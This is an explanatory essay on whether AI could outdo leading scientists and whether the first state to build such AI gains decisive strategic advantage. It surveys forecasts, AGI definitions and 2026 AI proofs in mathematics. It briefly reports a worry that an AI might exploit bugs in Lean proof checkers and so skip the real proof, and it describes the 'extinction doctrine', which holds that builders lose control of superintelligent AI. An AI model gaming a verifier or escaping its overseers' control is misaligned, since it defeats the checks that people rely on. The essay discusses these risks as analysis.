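# Whether AI could surpass top human scientists, and whether the first builder gains decisive strategic advantage

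## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Many of the people who build or govern artificial intelligence (AI) believe that AI systems will soon outperform leading scientists in most fields, and that the first state to build such systems will gain an advantage its rivals cannot overcome. People usually hold these beliefs together because they expect a country with millions of artificial scientists to out-invent every other country, in weapons as well as in medicine. But they are separate claims, and the first supports the second only if several other things are also true.

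### Models, agents and compute

The AI at issue is general-purpose AI, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. Its core is a *model*, a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called *weights*. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want. Rewards are easiest to give where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much of the recent progress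 has come in those fields.

A finished model is a file of weights. Anyone with the file can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow, so a thief who copies the file has the whole model. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run them and experiment on them. A company has to divide its chips among those uses. Models that reason at length before answering need more compute for each question, so the supply of chips limits both how many artificial scientists could work at once and how good they could be.

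Few organisations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model from scratch. The companies that train the most capable models, the *frontier labs*, are mostly in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. He counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by the performance of chip clusters, and China had about 15 percent. These figures are old for this field, but Segal, writing in 2026, still describes two dominant powers.

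He also points out that the phrase "the first state to build" leaves out the role of companies. For now, a handful of firms hold any American lead in AI. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These firms do not always do what their government wants. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using the company's model, Claude, to support operations in Iran.

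### The claims as their supporters state them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of both claims. He uses the term "powerful AI" to mean, roughly, AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies. In January 2026, he wrote that it might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). By June, he had made his forecast explicitly conditional on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve at predictable rates as developers add computing power and data. If those laws hold for "only a year or two longer", he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Segal finds that many lab leaders share this expectation and that other researchers are more sceptical.

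On the second claim, Amodei suggests that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He does not explain how he arrived at three years. He also has a stake in the matter, since his company sells the technology and the comparison supports his case for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

### Where the idea came from

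Both claims are older than the technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine of Newton's ability how it was built, then asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He supposed that America and Russia might build the first two machines, but he did not expect either country to win as a result. The machines would hold a summit and decide to merge, which could lead to world government. His guess for the date was 1978.

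Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its classic form. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often quote this conclusion, but some, such as Gizmodo, omit the condition. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the full sentence.

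The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the strategic half of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. Bostrom argued that a single project might get so far ahead of all others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, and he coined "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and thought Bostrom had shown that the possibility was worth studying but had hardly settled the question.

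In Bostrom's account the winner was a project, but in two widely read essays from 2024 it was a country or an alliance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to secure "robust military superiority". In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military edge, even against nuclear deterrents. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, credits these two essays more than any others with making the race argument prominent. He notes that earlier talk of an "AI race" had often meant ordinary economic competition. Soon after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI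 with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

### The argument in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected statements of this view and named it the "dominance doctrine". In their reconstruction, AI that automates AI research yields an insurmountable lead, the leader turns the lead into new weapons and other technology, and the weapons let it neutralise its opponents. Several assumptions sit inside those steps. Written out separately, they give five premises:

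1. AI will surpass the best scientists in most fields, and soon.
2. Such AI will produce new technology much faster than people do.
3. The first builder will keep its lead long enough to use it.
4. The lead can be turned into military or economic dominance, even over states with nuclear weapons.
5. The builder will control its AI and be willing to use the advantage.

The conclusion is that being first is decisive.

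Much of the argument's force comes from a feedback loop that connects the first three premises. AI progress now depends on human researchers, and rival labs all have good ones. Once AI systems do the research, each lab's progress depends on its best system. The leader's system is better, so it improves faster and the gap widens. On this reasoning, even a small initial lead could become impossible to close. Companies have applied the same logic to one another. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

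Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so a person can reject one and accept the rest. Premise 4, for instance, concerns what a state could do with a lasting lead in superhuman science if it had one. The argument as a whole is easier to doubt than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together a chance of about 33 percent.

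**Surpassing the scientists.** Machine intelligence might level off. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Brundage quotes, suggested in 2015 that AI could hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which may also limit human brains. Computers would then match people and have quicker access to knowledge, but would not become superintelligent. Bengio has since grown less doubtful, and later put superhuman intelligence 5 to 20 years away with 95 percent confidence. That range makes the word "soon" questionable. If the technology is two decades away, today's leader might not be the one who benefits, even if the rest of the argument is correct.

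**Faster technology.** Technology might advance slowly even if superhuman scientists existed. An associate editor of the volume in which Good's 1962 essay appeared added a note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. It is also unclear how much extra effort speeds progress. The researcher Katja Grace, reviewing Bostrom's model of intelligence growth, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. Some delays also don't depend on intelligence. Amodei, who expects AI to transform medicine, says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators.

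**Keeping the lead.** The first builder might not stay ahead if everyone speeds up together. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection to Bostrom in 2014. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Laggards can also learn from leaders cheaply. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can spread capabilities even when the stronger model's owners keep its weights secret. The reply to Hanson and Christiano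 is that a winner may not need a sudden leap. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended that position by analogy with historical cases, presenting it as one argument among many.

A country could stay years ahead in every scientific field and still be unable to impose its will on others. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. None of those opponents had nuclear weapons. The cases are imperfect guides, since a state might settle for disarming a rival without trying to govern it, but they do show that being much more powerful doesn't guarantee a decisive advantage.

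The last premise has two parts, control and willingness. Control is Good's forgotten condition. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose supporters largely accept the dominance doctrine's account of how fast and how far AI will develop, but expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI, making the first builder its first victim. The standard example for willingness is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The United States held back, and the Cold War followed. It is debatable whether the few early bombs would have been enough, but the episode shows that a government can believe it has a winning advantage and let it lapse. Bostrom, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, thinks that many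 of the motives for such restraint, including an unwillingness to stake everything on a 50-50 bet, would not constrain an artificial system.

Supporters of the "replacement doctrine", the third camp in the taxonomy of Amadori and colleagues, expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor weapons that prevail over all others. They can expect a lot from AI in the economy and still reject premise 4. The three camps overlap, and many experts hedge between them.

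### From "being first is decisive" to "we must race"

The five premises concern whoever is first. They leave open who that will be and whether anyone should try, so they don't imply, as some readers infer, that the reader's own country must race. Mateusz separates four theses that American advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI capable of giving a superpower decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still the country's best bet after its rivals have responded. The call to race depends on the fourth.

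The responses matter because a race can create the rival it was meant to beat. The Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the US-China commission for citing no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The evidence Mateusz could gather in early 2025 suggested that Beijing was mostly interested in particular applications of AI rather than world domination. He adds that if both countries race and neither can gain a decisive advantage, they could end up in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, with AI added to the weapons on both sides.

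## What it would mean for AI to surpass the best scientists

Premise 1 of the argument is that AI will surpass the best scientists in most fields. Forecasters predict dates for at least seven versions of that event. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes at Planned Obsolescence, points out that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take.

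### The thresholds, from easiest to hardest

The least demanding definition comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. His "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The website Frontier Voices describes this as the point where the system's failures stop being surprising. Legg reserves the ability to develop new scientific theories for "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. AGI as defined by that paper, or by Legg's minimal standard, could therefore arrive before any AI had matched a leading scientist.

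OpenAI's targets concern only AI research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it now has one. Its next target, an "automated AI researcher" working under human supervision, is vaguer. Fortune reports that the system would set its own research questions. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as handling entire research projects. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". The target could mean anything from one competent researcher to a whole laboratory, and OpenAI's post gives no test for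 deciding when the company has reached it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a stricter standard in the same field. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team in the world without AI. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact test based on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In a present-day lab, the AI would have to match the taste of a staff in which everyone was as good as the best researcher, using only 1 percent of the company's compute. It must also be able to do all the lab's coding on 5 percent, but it doesn't need to know any chemistry.

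Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, proposed in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) building AI that carries out research in the natural sciences autonomously, makes major discoveries and wins a Nobel Prize by 2050. The AI would also have to choose its topics strategically and explain the value of its results. Kitano treats the prize as a symbol of how important the discoveries should be, and he cares more about building machines that keep making such discoveries than about winning any award. In his view, a single discovery would not be enough, but people could consider the challenge met in practice once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human.

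Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he proposes testing for it by training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test would be hard to run fairly. Developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and what remained would be far smaller than the datasets labs use today, so a failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of imagination. On the other hand, the system would start with the theory's central physical insight, because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. An examiner who asked about gravity would also be telling the system which problem to work on.

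Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), another AI Futures Project term, must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's hypothetical test, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States, though it only has to do any tenth of them at once, using half the country's AI compute. The test is easier to meet than the definition, because leading scientists hold so few of those jobs that a system could pass without being able to automate any of theirs.

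Powerful AI adds numbers and speed. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
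3. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for itself.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except where the physical world or other software holds them up.
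6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" has no agreed test, so the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt translates it into work the system could do in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The system could advance AI research without people, at least about as fast as they would. In most relevant fields, it could take over nearly all the remote research work at almost any single company or laboratory. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Greenblatt infers these conditions from Amodei's text and invites corrections. He also quotes Anthropic's 2025 advice to the US government, which describes abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners. That bar is slightly lower, since matching them would be enough.

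Superintelligence is harder still. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, requires the AI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. It must do so on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI that only matched human experts across many fields would fall between the report's definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

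This order is approximate because some thresholds require depth in one field and others require breadth. For example, a SAR that was very bad at everyday planning would not even be a minimal AGI.

### Which scientists, and which parts of their work?

Amodei compares the AI he describes with a single Nobel Prize winner, but a field advances through many people who check and build on one another's work. Genewein and colleagues use something the size of a field as their standard. This is closer to what the strategic argument needs, because one more Einstein would not let a country out-invent all its rivals. For that, it would need AI that could outperform their scientific communities.

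**People with or without AI.** Cotra separates three stages of automation. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can produce anything without people, "parity" when it produces more alone than people do without AI, and "supremacy" when it produces more alone than people and AI do together. AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner no longer helps. SAR is a demanding kind of parity, because the human team consists of the world's best researchers. The AI Futures Project also says that a SAR would make all human researchers obsolete, but its test doesn't establish that, because an AI team that beat people working without AI might do even better with their help.

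Better tools also keep raising the level of human performance that AI would have to surpass. As Genewein and colleagues note, people could in theory pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. They avoid this by limiting the human experts to 2010 technology. The strategic argument, however, depends on how the AI compares with a rival country's scientists using that country's own AI, which might be only a little behind.

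**Solving problems or choosing them.** OpenAI's research intern only needs to do the tasks people give it, while a SAR and Kitano's AI scientist must choose problems well. Amodei doesn't include this skill in his list. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and as of August 2026 high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote.

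Researchers disagree about how much it matters to choose the right hypotheses to test. Kitano suggests that AI could test hypotheses in bulk, without judging their importance in advance, and find major discoveries among the results. He notes that early AI researchers dismissed brute force in chess, where it later succeeded. But he concedes that science differs from games because the possible hypotheses may be infinite, the data are often inaccurate, and experiments take time and money. The last difference seems the most serious, since bulk search is worthwhile only when tests are quick and inexpensive.

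Sceptics think current AI lacks something more basic. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that models will struggle to pose fresh questions without experience of the real world. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a related point using Einstein's account of discovery, in which an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms and logical deduction follows. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI has mastered statistical pattern-matching and is rapidly mastering formal proof, but argues that it lacks a mechanism for the jump, meaning the invention of a new explanation. Finding patterns in data is a poor substitute when observations are scarce, as they were when Einstein developed general relativity.

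**Laboratory work.** Most of these definitions cover only what a person could do at a computer. The 1911 test involves pure theory, while Greenblatt's conditions and the TED-AI test concern remote work. Amodei's definition also includes an AI that can direct experiments and might design its own equipment. Still, some discoveries depend on someone being present in the laboratory. Kitano describes how an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used an abnormally high concentration of chemicals, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed the film, and the work that followed led to plastics that conduct electricity. An AI that received only a report of a failed experiment might have missed the film.

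AI could surpass the best scientists in the quality, speed or cost of their work. The chemist Gabe Gomes told Scientific American that a student had complained when his group's AI system took half an hour to work out one step of a reaction. The same problem had taken Gomes more than a year as a graduate student. The system was far faster, but people could already solve the problem.

The AI Futures Project tries to measure quality separately. It places researchers on a bell curve and defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best person in the lab by twice the gap between that person and the median. The best of 1,000 researchers would be about three standard deviations above the median, so the AI would have to be about nine above it. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. The definition of SAR includes a compute budget, but Hassabis's test doesn't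 limit cost, so an AI could pass it while costing far more than the physicists it replaced.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI proves famous unsolved theorems but never poses an interesting question. It can do what Amodei gives as an example of his first property, but it is neither a SAR nor a winner of Kitano's challenge. It has surpassed mathematicians at one part of their job. That might still be enough to matter strategically if its skill extended to engineering problems, where no formal proof can settle whether an answer is right. People could supply the questions, because governments often know what they want, such as a quieter submarine or a better battery.

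AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task and meets none of the thresholds. Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for building it, rather than for a discovery it had made by itself. AlphaFold shows that a tool can change a science without being a scientist, so a list of discoveries made with AI can't by itself establish premise 1. A country with many such tools could also gain a scientific lead before any AI matched a top scientist in every part of research.

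A million copies of an AI slightly less able than the best human are harder to judge. They narrowly fail Amodei's first property. They might meet the 2026 description of SAR, since a company could well prefer a million very good researchers to a small team of the best, but they might fail the more exact 2025 test. More copies do little to improve the choice of experiments when a lab has only enough chips to run a few.

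A field of fifty thousand experts does 500,000 years of work in a decade. A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would match that in under three weeks, provided the work could be divided among them. But the copies might share the same blind spots and so repeat one another's mistakes. Having many copies would help most with tasks such as testing many variants of a design, and least where progress depends on one rare idea. Much of weapons development is work that can be sped up this way, so the number of copies could matter more to the strategic argument than the small gap in talent.

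### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | What it requires | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Doing the cognitive tasks that most people can do | Its failures on these tasks no longer surprise us |
| Automated AI researcher | Handling whole AI research projects under human supervision | No clear test; at a minimum, completing projects whose questions it chose |
| SAR | Doing AI research better than the world's best human team without AI | A lab would rather have the AI than that team |
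| Nobel Turing Challenge | Making a continuous flow of major discoveries autonomously, some worthy of a Nobel Prize | The Nobel committee has to worry about whether a candidate is human |
| AGI as Hassabis defines it | Having all human cognitive abilities, including scientific originality | Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 |
| TED-AI | Matching or beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Being able to automate 95 percent of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
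| Powerful AI | Being smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, working alone for weeks, and running as millions of fast copies | No official test; Greenblatt suggests automating AI research, most remote scientific research and most remote white-collar jobs |
| Superintelligence | Outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything | Beating tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, in about a tenth of the time |

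## What AI has achieved in mathematics and the sciences

AI has come closest to surpassing the best scientists in mathematics. Between July and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and one, the Riemann hypothesis, that had been open for more than 150 years. AI has achieved less in the experimental sciences, where its results include a drug in late-stage trials and some hypotheses that held up when people tested them in the laboratory. A state that wanted better weapons or medicines would need experimental results like these.

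### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the 2026 proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in full detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If every step passes, readers can accept the proof without trusting the author or even understanding the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same thing as the one mathematicians set out to prove.

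Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow, specialised work. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, and the people involved wrote no mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal.

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models became very good at finding these bugs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the proof, but Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also built one that comes with a mathematical proof that it is reliable.

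### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they train AI models. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies it by only seven, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024, researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. It can't be lower, because the answer alone has n² entries.

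OpenAI's system found that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof on October 2 that methods with this exponent exist, and a proof on November 24 that no method has a lower one. With the best possible method, doubling the number of rows and columns in the matrices makes the work about 4.76 times as large.

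The second half is a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources such networks need. Repeated compression would bring the resources below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

The October proof relied on a theory Strassen developed. After the proof's release, Rafael Pass proved the same bound in a different way, and three other mathematicians extended it to every number system where the question makes sense. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, using a model of computation without division. Omitting division makes little difference, since Strassen showed in 1973 that it doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit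 bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of 592 modules of the Lean code, which passed two separate checkers.

The theorem answers a central question of theoretical computer science, and few experts had expected this answer. It won't make today's computers faster, because it concerns how the amount of computation grows as matrices become ever larger.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the formula can be. For example, there are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10^20, and the hypothesis implies that the formula misses by less than 20 billion. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He proposed that every input at which the function equals zero has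 a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had instead produced a partial result about how many of the zeros lie on Riemann's line. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself do the checking, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through the argument and that one called the implications "staggering".

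On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Over months of work, he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. Claude then extended the argument into areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Within a day, volunteers had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

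1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

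The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so hidden malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

That makes the theorem about as certain as mathematics gets, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects extracting the ideas to take years. Reaching certainty through human checking takes much longer. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in it.

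Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they had long suspected would need a deep new idea. The proof does draw on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The analogy is only suggestive, because Zador is not a mathematician and compared the proofs with automated text analysis. If he is right, the proof weakens the case that great discoveries require new concepts, though it leaves open whether AI can invent them. A model can combine every branch of number theory, which few people know enough to do.

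### Hundreds of problems at once

Alpöge guided Claude closely, but *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results OpenAI released on October 6 came from a single prompt to a single agent. The problems came from most of the broad areas of mathematics. Some concerned the Kakeya problem, which in its simplest form is to find how small a region can be if a needle fits inside it pointing in every direction.

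*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 it had posed to an unreleased model. OpenAI counted about 234 of the 372 (63 percent) as fully solved and reported solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The solutions included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Leech and colleagues judged at least three to be worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only about a fifth of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs.

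Here people chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but otherwise mostly left the model to work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs between $100 and $1,000.

Checking was less uniform than for the Riemann hypothesis. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Among the others, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error and had repaired 14 more papers by October 10. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. The withdrawals still show why Lean matters, because when a model can write hundreds of papers in a week, checking by experts becomes the bottleneck unless a computer can do it.

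### Navier–Stokes, step by step

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are usually written as:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any external force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. The term ν∇²u describes how viscosity smooths differences in velocity. The second equation means that fluid never appears or disappears.

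In 1934, Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether the solutions stay smooth. If a fluid starts out moving smoothly, or at rest, and any outside force is smooth too, its speed might still become infinite at some point within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of whether this can happen.

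A rough calculation shows why the question was hard. For a swirl of width L and speed U, the self-carrying term is about U²/L and the viscous term is about νU/L², so the first is larger by a factor of UL/ν. The swirl's energy is proportional to U²L³. If the swirl shrinks to half its width and keeps its energy, its speed can rise by a factor of about 2.8, and UL/ν then rises by a factor of about 1.4 with each halving. Viscosity therefore becomes relatively weaker at small scales, where it would have to stop the speed from growing without limit. The limit on the fluid's total energy, the most obvious safeguard, can't rule out a swirl that keeps getting smaller and faster. In two dimensions, the same calculation gives a constant ratio, and mathematicians settled that case long ago.

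The calculation shows only that energy doesn't rule out an infinite speed, not that one ever occurs. It is easy to produce one by writing down any flow whose speed becomes infinite, putting it into the equations and solving for the force f that would cause it, but f then usually becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is to find a flow in which the other terms grow without limit yet cancel so exactly that f is smooth.

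Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed most of the strategy. Most researchers used computer simulations to look for flows that might break down, but Martínez-Zoroa worked out a method on paper in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. He and Córdoba stacked infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow so that the whole became singular. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

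OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI system found a proof. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all those still open. They asked some groups to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from other problems and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 found the proof. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti as it speeds up, while its total energy stays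 finite. A second model took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. That is thousands of times the cost of an average October result.

The credit is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using several companies' models to extend the same Spanish work, and the rumour turned out to be about them. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from what he and Alpöge had done on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says nobody there saw their work before its release. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve the models, but that it can't rule this out. Charles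 Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

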